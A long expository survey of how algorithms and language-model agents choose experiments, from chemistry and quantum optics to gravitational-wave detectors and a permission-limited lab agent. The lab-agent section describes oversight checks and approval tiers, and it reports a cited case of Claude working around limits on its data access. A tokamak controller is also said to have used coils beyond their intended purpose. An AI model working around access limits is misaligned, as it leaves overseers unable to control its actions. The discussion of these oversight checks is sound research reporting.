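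The laboratory ran all 1,728, so that any strategy could be tested against real results. The algorithm was Bayesian optimisation. After each round it fitted a statistical model to the yields so far and rated every untried reaction x by its *expected improvement*,

EI(x) = average of max(yield of x − best yield so far, 0)

Suppose the best yield so far is 80 percent. A reaction certain to give 82 percent has an expected improvement of 2 points, while one with an even chance of giving 60 or 100 percent has an expected improvement of 10, because a yield of 60 uses up one experiment but leaves the best yield at 80. The rule therefore ranks some risky reactions above safe ones. To fill a batch of five, the program picked the reaction with the highest expected improvement, treated its own prediction as the result, and then picked the next.

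Fifty chemists and engineers played the same problem as an online game. They could run up to 20 batches of five experiments and had to rely only on their own knowledge, without books or databases. Twenty-eight of them came within 1 percent of the best possible yield. The algorithm reached the best yield in every run, typically within 50 experiments, although it started from random reactions.

Many players stopped early, which makes the comparison harder to judge, so Shields and colleagues calculated two limits. If players who stopped would never have improved, the algorithm was better on average after the fifth batch. If they would all have reached 100 percent in their next batch, there was no significant difference. The true result lies between these limits, so the algorithm was probably better. The chemists' first choices were better than random ones. Starting the algorithm from those choices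 helped it in the first batch but made little difference later.

Everyone in the game used the same list, so the algorithm's advantage came entirely from making better choices. But it could only find good reactions that were on the list. The three best reactions all used the ligand CgMe-PPh, which Shields and colleagues describe as less conventional. Without that ligand, the list would have had 1,584 reactions instead of 1,728 and none of the best three. A chemist who had written down 12 familiar ligands might well have left it out.

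In the *Peer Review File* (2021), a referee raised a related objection to the first version of the study, noting that the article mentioned millions of plausible reactions but tested the method on lists of fewer than 4,000. The referee also thought that running every reaction beforehand defeated the purpose of choosing. The objection about size is fair. But running every reaction is the only way to know how close a strategy came to the best result.

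Later work applied the method to reactions that nobody had fully mapped. *A multi-objective active learning platform and web app for reaction optimization* reports a search for both high yield and the right mirror-image form of the product. With two different starting materials, the search needed 15 and 24 experiments, out of 1,728 possible ones, to beat earlier campaigns run by people. *Highly parallel optimisation of chemical reactions through automation and machine intelligence* presents Minerva, a system that designs whole 96-well plates of experiments. It outperformed plates that chemists designed for a difficult nickel-catalysed reaction, and for two drug ingredients it found several sets of conditions with yield and selectivity above 95 percent. These tests are more realistic than the game but harder to interpret, because people who plan their own campaign may be drawing on a different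 list, which could account for part of the gain.

### Language models on the same lists

Since 2025, several groups have replaced the statistical algorithm with a general language model, whose training already covers a good deal of chemistry. In *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers*, MacKnight, Regio and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on six sets of completed reactions. On the five sets with a single goal, the leading language models matched or beat Bayesian optimisation, with the largest advantage where good reactions were rare. Bayesian optimisation did better on the sixth, where the aim was to make one product while avoiding another. If a model suggested a reaction that was not on the list, the benchmark recorded no result but still counted the suggestion as one of the model's experiments.

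The results varied with how hard the list was. On one set, even random choice typically found a reaction with nearly 100 percent conversion, so a clever method could gain little. Some lists also include the starting materials among the choices, so a program can raise its score by switching to an easier product, which doesn't help a chemist who needs a particular molecule.

The review *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) argues that language models should be judged against established optimisers, not random search. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on seven sets of results. They scored random choice as 0 and the best statistical method for each set as 1. The language models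 beat the best statistical method on two of the seven sets, but no version's average score reached 1.

Akke and colleagues tested how much chemical knowledge helped the models by giving them prompts with progressively less chemical information. One prompt gave the full chemical names, another replaced the names but kept the chemical properties, and a third used only meaningless labels. Knowing the chemistry gave an average advantage of about one batch of experiments, but the results varied so much that the true benefit could be zero. The models usually did about as well without the names as with them, which suggests that they were using the chemical properties and not simply recalling published results.

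The models also stayed close to what they had already tried. Exploring came up in 92 percent of their written reasoning, but the untested options they chose tended to be small variations on earlier experiments. MacKnight and colleagues, however, found that language models explored more broadly than Bayesian optimisation. The two findings may be compatible, because the groups measured different things. MacKnight and colleagues measured how evenly a model used each ingredient over a whole campaign. A model that changes one ingredient at a time could score well on that measure while staying close to its earlier experiments.

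One of the seven sets came from the palladium reaction that Shields and colleagues had mapped. GPT-5.4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the best ligand for this reaction, CgMe-PPh, even though it was on the list. They did so whether or not they could reason at length or consult a statistical model. Even when a chemist includes an unconventional option, a model trained on chemists' writing may therefore fail to choose it.

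### Noticing that the list is too short

Chemists can't tell from a scorer's ratings whether a better experiment exists outside the list, but a run of disappointing results can suggest it. In *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a language model sets up and supervises Bayesian optimisation, which makes the routine choices. In one test, the model had to mix a liquid whose droplets met a surface at 65 degrees, give or take one. After correcting a measurement fault, it got from 71.4 to 67.8 degrees. It then concluded that the target was probably out of reach with the reagents supplied and recommended a different formulation. People still decided what went into the machine, so the model could not make the change itself.

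Möller and colleagues also describe an earlier catalyst search with 25 adjustable quantities, in which people and a language model had 160 experiments each. The model concentrated on a narrow range of recipes, while a team of experts tried more varied ones and found a catalyst that was more active, on average, than those from two runs of the model. The people spent 34.7 hours thinking, and the model took about one hour. So a machine does not always search more widely than people, even though the chemists in the studies above were often too cautious.

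*LLM-Guided Dynamic Action Spaces for Synthesizable Molecular Optimization* (2026) uses a language model to improve a molecule on a computer by applying one reaction after another. People supply 115 validated reaction templates, each of which describes a type of reaction without fixing every ingredient. For each molecule, the model selects suitable templates and names specific building blocks to react with it. The model can therefore generate its own candidate reactions, but only of the types the templates describe. Because the work is computational, nobody had to buy or handle the building blocks.

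Shields and colleagues tried a more modest extension. After the game, they ran most of the same conditions with two ligands from outside the list to test whether models trained on the original 1,728 reactions could predict the results. For one ligand, the best model predicted them well, with an R² of 0.88, where 1 would be perfect. For the other, every model predicted yields that were much too high but still ranked the best conditions among the highest. A scorer can therefore help somewhat in deciding what to add to the list, but its ratings are less reliable for chemicals unlike those in its training data.

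### Twenty options against a hundred

A simple calculation can separate the effects of a longer list, a better source and better choosing. Suppose that the results of the options on a list follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If a laboratory could identify the best of N independent options, its result would average

μ + σ × m(N)

where m(N) is the average of the largest of N random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table gives σ × m(N), the amount by which the best option exceeds the mean.

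| Options on the list | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 5.8 |

Going from 100 options to 10,000 raises the best option, on average, from 2.5 to 3.9 of the ordinary source's standard deviations above the mean. The best of 20 options from a more varied source averages 2.8 on the same scale, which is better than the best of 100 ordinary ones. The ordinary source would need about 240 options to match those 20, and the best of 10,000 ordinary options is only about as good as the best of 120 varied ones. For example, if both sources have a mean yield of 40 percent, with standard deviations of 10 and 15 points, the best of 100 ordinary options averages 65 percent, the best of 10,000 averages 79 percent, and the best of 20 varied options averages 68 percent.

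Picking ligands from different chemical groups, as Shields and colleagues did, is one way to increase the spread. A wider spread also produces worse failures. These matter little for yields, where only the best result counts, but a longer or more unusual list is also more likely to contain something harmful, as was true for the oracle.

The advantage of the 20 depends heavily on both sources having the same mean. It disappears if the varied source averages 0.3 lower, which is 3 points of yield in the example. Unusual chemicals could easily be that much worse on average. The amines in the vanadium borate experiments were not clearly worse, but they were all ordinary products from major suppliers.

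The calculation also assumes that the laboratory can tell which option is best. If it has to rely on a scorer for a single pick, and the scores have a correlation r with the true results, the formula becomes

μ + r × σ × m(N)

provided that scores and results are jointly normal. Here r measures the quality of the choosing, N is the size of the list, and μ and σ describe its source. With a list of 100 and r = 0.5, the pick averages 1.25 above the mean. Perfect choosing would double that, whereas a list a hundred times longer would raise it by only 54 percent. The game and the language-model benchmarks compare different values of r on a fixed list. The extra 28 amines, by contrast, gave a longer list with the choosing held constant.

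Scorers also tend to do worse on unfamiliar options. If r is about a tenth lower for the varied source than for the ordinary one, the varied source's 20 options lose their advantage over the ordinary source's 100. Language models that avoid the best ligand show how this can happen. A laboratory that tests many options and updates its scores may correct such errors, so the single-pick formula probably overstates the problem for long campaigns.

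The yields of reactions on a combinatorial list are rarely independent. If yields depended only on the ligand, the 1,728 palladium reactions would amount to 12 independent options, and the best of these would average 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. If all the reactions were independent, the best would average about 3.4. The actual figure is somewhere in between, but adding a new ligand usually helps more than testing the old ones at another temperature.

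Real yields are not normally distributed either. They cannot exceed 100 percent, and in all six sets that MacKnight and colleagues used, poor results outnumbered good ones. In one set, about 35 percent of the reactions gave almost no product. When options either work or fail, the more useful figure is the chance that a list contains at least one that works, calculated in the same way as the chance of a harmful entry. This is 63 percent for 100 options that each have a 1 percent chance of working, and 64 percent for 20 options at 5 percent each. Here too, a better source can make up for a list one-fifth as long.

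### Unsafe, unobtainable or hopeless

Chemists often have good reasons to leave reactions out. Removing poor options raises the mean of the list, and in the calculation a difference of 0.3 was enough to cancel the advantage of a more varied source. Jia and colleagues suggest listing all the options, removing those that are impossible, too costly or unsafe, and then choosing at random from the rest. Their own random reactions followed this advice. For instance, the program avoided strongly basic mixtures because the amines would not have picked up the necessary charge.

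*Which Reaction Conditions Work on Drug-Like Molecules?*, which draws on 66,000 experiments, notes that cost, availability in bulk or the difficulty of purifying the product can keep an otherwise superior reagent off a test plate. Excluding such reagents makes sense if the aim is to manufacture a drug by the tonne, since a higher yield is little use if nobody can buy enough of the catalyst. It makes less sense if the aim is only to learn whether a reaction is possible, since chemists might find a cheaper substitute later. New reagents also lack data, so chemists must deliberately include them on plates until there are enough results to judge them fairly.

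A laboratory can check whether a chemical is unsafe or unobtainable by reading a hazard sheet or a supplier's catalogue. It is harder to know that a reaction is hopeless without running it, and chemists' lists seem most likely to be wrong about these reactions. When only the model trained on chemists' vanadium borate reactions predicted failure, it was wrong more than two-thirds of the time. Shields and colleagues excluded bidentate ligands because of a mechanism, which is a better reason than habit, but the commercial process shows that such a rule can have exceptions. A laboratory could keep its safety exclusions strict and spend a few experiments in each campaign on options that its chemists consider hopeless. Failures would use only a few wells on a plate and would provide negative results, which published data usually lack.

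## Optics experiments built by machine from a human list of parts

In optics, some programs choose how many parts an experiment has and how to connect them, and people write only the list of parts. In drug screens and palladium reactions, people also set the number of components. The program chooses two drugs and a cell line for each experiment in a drug screen, and one ligand, one base and one solvent for each palladium reaction.

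### How Melvin searched

Mario Krenn, then a doctoral student in Vienna, wrote one of the first such programs in 2014. He wanted new ways of entangling photons, the particles of light. Measurements on *entangled* particles give linked results, even though no single particle has a definite value beforehand. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) quote Krenn's explanation, which uses colours. Two photons are entangled in two dimensions if both turn out red or both turn out green, and in three dimensions if both may also turn out blue. The real experiments used the twist of the light wave instead of its colour.

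One target was a three-dimensional *GHZ state* of three photons, named after the physicists Greenberger, Horne and Zeilinger:

|ψ⟩ = (|0,0,0⟩ + |1,1,1⟩ + |2,2,2⟩) / √3

In this state, all three photons give the same result, which is 0, 1 or 2. Theorists had described the state, but nobody knew a practical way to make it.

In *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments*, Krenn, Malik and colleagues (2015) describe how a program called Melvin searched for experiments. People gave it a toolbox of beam splitters, mirrors, prisms, holograms that change a photon's twist, and a "parity sorter" that separates even twists from odd ones. Every design began with two crystals that produce pairs of entangled photons. Melvin placed parts at random along six possible paths, then calculated the resulting quantum state algebraically by applying the effect of each part in turn. If the state met criteria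 that people had set, Melvin removed unnecessary parts and reported the design. Otherwise, it started again.

The toolbox allowed about 10¹⁵ arrangements. In roughly 150 hours on a laptop, Melvin found 51 designs, each for a different type of entanglement, and one of them made the GHZ state. That design needs only a parity sorter, a mirror, a hologram and a beam splitter besides the crystals and detectors. The two crystals give nine combinations of twists, and the sorter removes the four in which one pair has even twists and the other has odd twists. Detecting one photon then leaves three photons, but one of these is entangled in only two dimensions. The hologram and beam splitter add the missing dimension. The hologram shifts the twist of the photon that is about to be detected, and the beam splitter mixes that photon with another so that nobody can tell which crystal each came from.

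Melvin could also save a useful arrangement as a new part. Krenn and colleagues tested this on a second task, which was to find arrangements that turn a set of photon states into one another in a cycle. Without saving, 250 hours of searching produced a few cycles of four and six steps and none of three or eight. With saving, Melvin found all four kinds within eight hours in each of ten trials.

A saved arrangement consists of the original parts, so it can't do anything they couldn't, but saving it changes which designs the search reaches in a reasonable time. People can have the same effect by supplying a ready-made assembly, such as the parity sorter, which is built from beam splitters, mirrors and a prism. Krenn, Erhard and Zeilinger (2020), in *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments*, report that adding the parity sorter to the toolbox made the search for the GHZ state about 25 times faster.

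### Twelve parts and 10³¹ arrangements

The same review counts the arrangements that a typical toolbox allows. Suppose the toolbox has 12 parts and the table has six light paths. Ten of the parts sit in a single path, so each can go in six places. The other two parts each join two paths, which gives 6 × 5 = 30 places. There are therefore 60 + 60 = 120 ways to add a part, and an experiment with 15 parts allows

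120¹⁵ ≈ 1.5 × 10³¹

sequences, if each part can appear more than once. This overstates the number of different experiments, because the order of two parts often makes no difference when they are in separate paths. But even if the order never mattered, about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ arrangements would remain. A computer that checked a million of them every second would need more than 800,000 years.

The number of parts in an experiment is the exponent in the count of possible sequences, so a small addition to the toolbox greatly increases that count. A thirteenth optical part that sits in one path would double the number of 15-part sequences, and one that joins two paths would multiply it by 28. A 207th drug, by comparison, would have lengthened the list of drug pairs by 1 percent. Anyone can read a list of 12 parts in a minute, but they will learn very little from it about the particular experiments a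 program will build.

### Ten dimensions from two crystals

In one search, Krenn let Melvin use two crystals, each producing pairs entangled in three dimensions. He expected the result to have at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. Melvin found designs for 21 types of entanglement, and one of them had ten dimensions.

Krenn and his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, took several days to work out how Melvin's design worked. They had expected each crystal to produce one pair of photons. In Melvin's design, one crystal produces all four, and nothing in the experiment reveals which crystal it was. The photons can then also be entangled through their source, which provides the extra dimension. Leonard Mandel's group had used a similar technique in the early 1990s, but nobody had connected it with this kind of entanglement. Krenn had never heard of the technique, and it was not in the toolbox.

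This is the best evidence that composing experiments from a fixed list can lead to a discovery. Once the physicists understood the technique, they applied it to many other cases by hand. They also noticed that the number of ways to combine photon sources followed a sequence known from graph theory, the mathematics of networks. According to Dharna and colleagues, this link has led to further predictions, some of which several groups have since observed in the laboratory.

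Physicists also built some of Melvin's designs. *Multi-photon entanglement in high dimensions* (2015) describes one of the first, in which two photons are entangled in three dimensions and the third in two. The GHZ state took more than three years from design to result. *Experimental GHZ Entanglement beyond Qubits* (2017) reports the first experiment to produce it and credits Melvin with the method. The review *Twisted Photons* (2017) gives its fidelity, or how closely the real state matches the intended one, as 75.2 percent, plus or minus 2.9 points. If one of the photons had been entangled in only two dimensions, the fidelity could not have exceeded 66.7 percent, so the experiment produced the new kind of state, though imperfectly.

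*Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) counts about a dozen new laboratory experiments that came from this approach. People can also use Melvin with another technology by changing its list of parts. In *Experimental high-dimensional Greenberger-Horne-Zeilinger entanglement with superconducting transmon qutrits* (2021), physicists replaced the optical parts with the operations of a superconducting chip. Melvin found a circuit of nine operations for a GHZ state, which the physicists then ran on the chip.

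Another group's program builds experiments in a more regular way. It starts with one block of optical parts, tunes the block's eight settings, and adds another block if the result is not good enough. For an experiment on copying quantum states, it stopped at three blocks after 30 minutes on a laptop. Krenn and colleagues report in their review that the finished experiment reached an average fidelity above 98 percent.

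### A grid that contains many detectors

Krenn later applied machine design to much larger instruments. Two colliding black holes, for example, produce gravitational waves, which stretch space in one direction while squeezing it in another. The LIGO observatories in the United States detect these waves with an *interferometer*, which splits a laser beam between two arms 4 kilometres long and compares the light that returns.

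In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023; final version 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari first count the layouts possible with one laser and two kinds of part, beam splitters and mirrors. With two beam splitters and one mirror, each splitter can face two ways, which gives four combinations. The first splitter goes in the laser beam and the second in any of the three paths that leave the first. The mirror can then go in any of seven stretches of path, so these three parts allow 4 × 3 × 7 = 84 layouts. Including every other mix of three splitters and mirrors brings the total to 225. Five parts allow 59,759 layouts and eight allow more than a billion, even though the count leaves out layouts in which the light travels in a loop.

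The group designed a single adjustable interferometer that contains a great many layouts, to avoid trying them one at a time. It is a square grid of cells, each with four mirrors around either a beam splitter or a device that steers light differently depending on its direction. Light enters the grid on three sides and reaches a detector on the fourth. Letting nearly all the light through a mirror effectively removes it, so a program can change the layout by changing numbers. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers, and a five-by-five grid has up to 463. One combination of settings reproduces LIGO Voyager, a human design for a future upgrade.

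The search program, Urania, tries to make the following score as low as possible (in simplified form):

L = average of log S(f) + α × (penalty for light passing through the optics) + β × (penalty for light at the detector)

S(f) is the noise at frequency f divided by the detector's response to a gravitational wave of that frequency. The penalties rise steeply when the light is strong enough to distort a part or overload the detector. A standard physics simulator calculates S at 100 frequencies. When the group used fewer, Urania produced designs that were extremely sensitive only at the frequencies tested and so were useless as detectors.

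Urania keeps a pool of designs, improves a thousand at a time in small steps, and puts the better versions back. A separate routine removes parts that make no difference. The search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

For a fair comparison, the group also tuned more than 50 settings of Voyager for each astronomical target. A design that beat the tuned Voyager therefore needed a better layout as well as better settings.

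| Target | Frequencies (Hz) | Designs better than tuned Voyager | Largest gain in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General purpose | 20–5,000 | 7 | 4.2 times |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 | 10 | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 | 3 | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 | 39 | 5.3 times |

These are the largest gains, and the averages across each range are lower. On average, the best supernova design is 1.6 times as sensitive as the tuned Voyager, and the best design for neutron-star mergers is 4.1 times as sensitive. A detector that is twice as sensitive can detect sources twice as far away, so it covers eight times the volume of space. On that basis, the 2023 version of *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* gives a nearly 69-fold gain in volume for neutron-star mergers. The abstract of a later version gives a maximum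 of 50-fold.

### How much people could explain

The group simplified three of the designs by hand and worked out how they operate. Most of the designs they examined share an unusual layout in which each arm has its own laser and the beam splitter at the corner combines the light. In LIGO, one laser feeds both arms through a beam splitter. The general-purpose design needs two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager needs one of 152 watts. The layout resembles one that the physicist Ronald Drever published in 1983, so Urania, like Melvin, had partly rediscovered an old idea.

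The supernova design also relies on a known effect. Light bouncing between two 10-gram mirrors pushes on them and acts like a spring. Urania placed this spring inside a ring of other mirrors, where it amplifies the signal about a thousandfold but adds little noise. Krenn and colleagues describe this as a new generalisation of a technique that physicists had applied to LIGO's standard layout.

Simplifying a design can reduce its performance. For neutron-star mergers, the version the group could explain is only half as sensitive as Urania's original. By the same cube rule, that would cut a 69-fold gain in volume to about ninefold. Many of the other designs remain unexplained. In *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, where Krenn did this work, describes many of Urania's techniques as still "completely alien" to the researchers.

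### What the list of parts controls

Urania could not have invented a new kind of light detector, because every grid ends in the same kind. King distinguishes between recombining known operations and creating a new measurement, and both programs recombine known operations.

Leaving a part off the list does not always rule out its effect. Melvin's toolbox had no filters for dimming a beam, so in designs that needed one, Melvin used beam splitters and discarded half the light. Anyone who leaves out a part to prevent an effect therefore has to consider whether the remaining parts can produce it together.

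Combinations of parts can also produce effects that nobody would expect from reading the list. Light builds up between facing mirrors, so the beam there can be far stronger than the laser that feeds it. The limits on Urania's designs allowed up to 3.5 megawatts to reflect from a part, although a single laser may supply only 36 watts. The group had to limit this power for the design as a whole, because checking each part would not have controlled it.

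The simulation also restricts the search, because a program cannot correct for anything the simulation leaves out. Urania's main score did not include the noise from heat in the mirror coatings. When the group calculated this noise for the simplified designs, it was far too high in those with very short distances between mirrors. The group raised the minimum distance from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised these designs again.

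People also choose the goal, and defining it loosely can help. Melvin's search for the GHZ state could accept any state that physicists could easily convert into it, so millions of times as many results were acceptable. For a later search, Krenn and colleagues chose criteria that let some failures through, because a scientist could often turn a near miss into a working design.

When a program composes experiments from a list of parts, there is no assurance that a person has considered each experiment. A fusion experiment shows how this can matter outside a simulation. Researchers trained a program to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a machine that confines extremely hot gas. The program kept the gas stable, but it used coils that engineers had installed for another purpose, which put a heavy mechanical strain on the machine. Dharna and colleagues recount that the physicists asked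 the team not to do this again because they feared it would eventually break the equipment. The team removed those coils from the list of available actions only after someone had seen how the program used them. The retrained program controlled the gas without the strain.

In the optics work, people had a chance to catch such problems earlier. Nobody could read all the arrangements Melvin could try, but a physicist could read 51 finished designs, and anyone building one had to understand it well enough to align the parts. If a robot built each design as soon as the program found it, this check would disappear.

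### Fifty detectors that nobody has built

In theory, Melvin's GHZ design produces the target state perfectly, but the laboratory version reached 75 percent fidelity. That was enough to show that such a state could exist, which was the aim. A detector has to be more sensitive than the alternatives, so a similar gap between its calculated and actual performance could remove its advantage.

Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* confirms that nobody has built any of Urania's layouts. It suggests building a small prototype at Caltech to test the main physics of one of them. The scores leave out some noise, including noise from the wires that hold the mirrors and from the systems that keep them aligned. The general-purpose design would need better mirror coatings to reach its full gain at low frequencies.

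There is some evidence that the designs could survive ordinary manufacturing errors. Krenn and colleagues randomly changed every setting of the three simplified designs by about 0.1 percent or less, then readjusted those that an operator could tune, such as laser power. The designs lost sensitivity, but not drastically. But this test was also a simulation. Urania's designs are better according to a good model of the physics, but it is still unknown whether they would make better detectors.

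Recent work has concentrated on better ways to search. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) train neural networks to replace much of the slow simulation. In *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, a 2026 conference abstract, Klimesch and Krenn present a faster simulator and argue that people will need new tools to understand the designs it helps find.

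Lanchares, Mornas and colleagues (2026), in *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks*, give the machine less freedom. Their program chooses the length and direction of the arms at two sites, then tunes the optics inside. It always keeps the usual L shape, so it can only adjust a layout that people chose. The detectors are fictional, and this work too is entirely simulated.

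## Laboratory agents that keep to a list or extend it

Melvin and Urania assemble their own experiments and rate them with a simulation. Some laboratory programs built around language models choose only among experiments that people have already prepared, while others can add explanations, procedures or equipment.

### A scorer for a fixed library

*MECHVAR* (Guo, 2026) describes a program that only scores. It is meant for machine-learning research, where a change to a model often improves the results for unknown reasons. For example, a model that uses the links between data points may do better because the links carry useful information, because the change added capacity, or because the links let the model recognise individual cases. The user gives MECHVAR a finite set of such explanations, a finite library of *probes* (follow-up experiments such as removing a component and retraining),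 and the result that each explanation predicts for each probe.

MECHVAR scores a probe e by how much these predictions vary:

score(e) = Σ p(h) × (m(h, e) − μ(e))²

Here p(h) is the current probability of explanation h, m(h, e) is the result h predicts for probe e, and μ(e) is the average of these predictions, weighted by p(h). The program runs the probe with the highest score, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule and rescores the remaining probes.

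In Guo's worked example, three explanations with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 predict results of 0.15, 0.75 and 0.40. The weighted average is 0.38, and the score, which is the variance around that average, is 0.0676. The score is also a sum over pairs of explanations. The first two contribute 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6², or 0.054, so a person can see that about 80 percent of the score comes from separating them.

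In the enzyme laboratory, where the prediction is the chance of a positive result, the formula gives 0.25 for the antibody test, 0.09 for growing the cells cooler and 0 for repeating the activity test. Expected information gain ranks them in the same order. Guo proves that the two scores rank probes alike when the differences between predictions are small compared with the measurement noise. For 100 explanations and 200 probes, the variance takes 10 microseconds to compute and expected information gain takes 58 milliseconds, although this difference hardly matters if each experiment takes a day. The main weakness of the variance is that it assumes all measurements are equally noisy, so MECHVAR would rate a probe on an unreliable instrument as highly as the same probe on a good one.

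Guo also tested the effect of wrong predictions. In each of 1,250 simulated tasks, the program could run four of ten probes to identify which of five explanations was true. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which it succeeded as random errors in the predictions grew.

| Standard deviation of the prediction errors | Random choice | Expected information gain | MECHVAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.9 | 100 | 100 |
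| 0.5 | 75.3 | 94.1 | 94.3 |
| 1.0 | 50.3 | 64.6 | 65.4 |

An error of 1.0 is severe because the program assumed measurement noise of only 0.22. Expected information gain lost just as much accuracy, so the predictions caused the loss, not the scoring formula. Noisy measurements reduced accuracy less, and MECHVAR still identified the true explanation 94.7 percent of the time when the real noise was three times what the program assumed.

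Results also depend on what the score measures. In a test on handwritten digits, Guo planted the causes of a model's performance and compared MECHVAR with a rule that ran whichever probe was predicted to give the highest accuracy. Both rules had the same library and predictions. After one probe, MECHVAR had found the cause 89 percent of the time and the other rule 62 percent.

MECHVAR does not generate hypotheses or probes. If the true explanation is missing from its hypotheses, more probes can only shift probability among wrong explanations. Guo states that the program cannot recover from this.

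### An agent confined to 28 wells

A language-model agent can read papers, write code and interpret data, but the laboratory can still limit it to a list when it uses an instrument. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) set up such an agent at the University of Toronto in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*. Their experiment compared ways of oxidizing p-toluidine, a simple organic chemical, into a dye. Six oxidant systems at four doses each, plus four controls, filled 28 small wells on a plate.

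People prepared the plate by hand and stopped the reactions after 16 hours. They then loaded the plate into an instrument that separates the chemicals in a sample and identifies them by mass. Each injection analyses one well. The agent decided which well to inject next, interpreted the result and chose whether to repeat a failed measurement. The table shows what the agent needed permission to do.

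| Operation | Authorisation |
|---|---|
| Read the project's records, search the literature, analyse data | Access to the project |
| Register a plate, or inject a single sample outside a campaign | A person must switch on "agent execution" |
| Start a campaign | A person must approve the goal, the measure of success, the wells, the method, the injection volume and the maximum number of injections |
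| Inject or repeat an approved well | No further approval, but software checks each request |
| Approve a campaign, use a well outside it, exceed its injection limit or delete records | The agent cannot do this |

The agent can use the instrument only by sending requests. Software on two computers checks that the well is on the approved list, the method is the approved one, injections remain and the instrument is free. A person can also press an emergency stop to block further requests.

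These checks blocked or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls. One was an attempt to inject a sample before the researcher had switched on agent execution. In the other 11 cases, the checks prevented duplicate requests, a second campaign on the same experiment and clashes over the instrument. The agent never asked for an unapproved method or went over the injection limit. The checks therefore worked in ordinary use, but the record gives little evidence of how they would withstand a system trying to get round them.

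The agent worked for up to eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher. It found that potassium permanganate at the highest dose produced the most dye. The best well with any other oxidant produced about 8 percent as much. Some of the weaker oxidants used up nearly all the starting material without making much dye, so an agent that looked only for the loss of starting material would have chosen badly. Chemists later confirmed the product and the winning condition.

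This campaign did not show how good the agent's choices are, because the researcher asked for every well to be measured. Liu and colleagues therefore replayed the recorded data with limits of 1 to 28 injections. A simulated instrument returned the recorded file for each well the agent chose. The agent typically reached the best condition at about its seventh injection, against an average of 14.5 for a random order. It identified that condition in two of three runs with a limit of four injections, and in every run with a limit of eight or more. In the only run with 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in order and reached the best one at the 21st.

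Random order is a weak comparison. On this plate, testing the highest dose of each oxidant first would have found the best well within six injections, without a language model. Nobody could have known beforehand that this rule would work, but it is a natural one to try. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the agent with fixed schedules or Bayesian optimisation.

The agent's model, Claude Opus 5, is far more capable than MECHVAR, but it had little control over what happened at the instrument. Choosing one of 28 wells conveys at most 4.8 bits of information, and even that figure overstates the choice's physical effect. Each injection used 0.2 microlitres of a finished reaction, so a different order would have left the laboratory in almost the same state. In the real campaign, the laboratory measured every well, so the order mostly determined when the researcher learned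 each result.

The list gave this protection even though the agent had proposed the oxidants and doses itself, from the chemicals the laboratory had in stock. Chemists reviewed the design, but Liu and colleagues also write that people designed the plate, so it is unclear how much the chemists changed. Once the wells were full, the agent could not add another candidate. However, the checks do not assess chemical hazards, so safety still depended on what had gone into the plate.

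Besides choosing from the list, the agent could also search the web, run its own code and write to the researchers in a shared chat. When the software blocked the agent's first injection, the agent posted the request in the chat so that the researcher could switch on agent execution. The designers intended this, but it shows that an agent with a short list of wells can still influence the people who control the list.

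The injection limit was also less firm than it looked. The researcher raised it from 20 to 30 by writing directly to the campaign record, because the interface did not allow changes to an approved campaign. The limit therefore depended on who could edit that record as well as on the software checks. More generally, stated restrictions do not always hold. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), for example, describes cases in which Claude worked around limits on its access to data.

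### Adding hypotheses when predictions fail

MECHVAR can't detect when the true explanation is missing, but the program described in *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) can check for signs of this. It keeps a pool of hypotheses, each a set of equations for how a system behaves. Like MECHVAR, it prioritizes experiments for which the hypotheses predict different results. Before it learns from a new result, it checks how well its best hypothesis predicted that result. If the error is too large, the program prompts a language model to suggest new equations that might fit the data better.

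The language model only suggests hypotheses, each a set of equations. Ordinary numerical software fits each new set and compares it with the others, using a score that rewards a good fit and usually penalises extra parameters. The software then drops the weakest hypotheses if the pool is full. A poor suggestion therefore wastes some computing time but cannot directly start an experiment.

Murphy tested the program on simulated enzyme reactions with seven settings, including temperature, acidity and the concentrations of several chemicals. The program began with three measurements, nine textbook rate laws and up to 12 suggestions from the language model, and could then choose 22 more experiments. In one run, an inhibitor and temperature both affected the reaction. The check failed after the sixth and fifteenth measurements, and the second round of suggestions included an equation that sharply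 reduced the error.

For a reaction of this type, Murphy's program reached a prediction error of 0.033 after 15 measurements, within the pass mark of 0.05. An earlier system, LLM-AutoSciLab, had an error of 0.75. The equation Murphy's program selected contained the true law but multiplied it by three factors that did not belong. But for a reaction that followed a less common law, the program's error was 0.115, while LLM-AutoSciLab passed with 0.018. Averaged over many reactions, Murphy's program needed fewer experiments to make good predictions.

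In all these tests, people defined the range of experiments the program could choose from. The program could set the seven quantities to any values within their ranges, but it always measured the speed of the reaction. In a test on 30 simulated patients with diabetes, it chose from 48 combinations of meals and insulin doses. For simulated nerve cells, it chose from 90 patterns of electric current. In both cases it could invent new explanations of the results, but it could not add experiments to the list.

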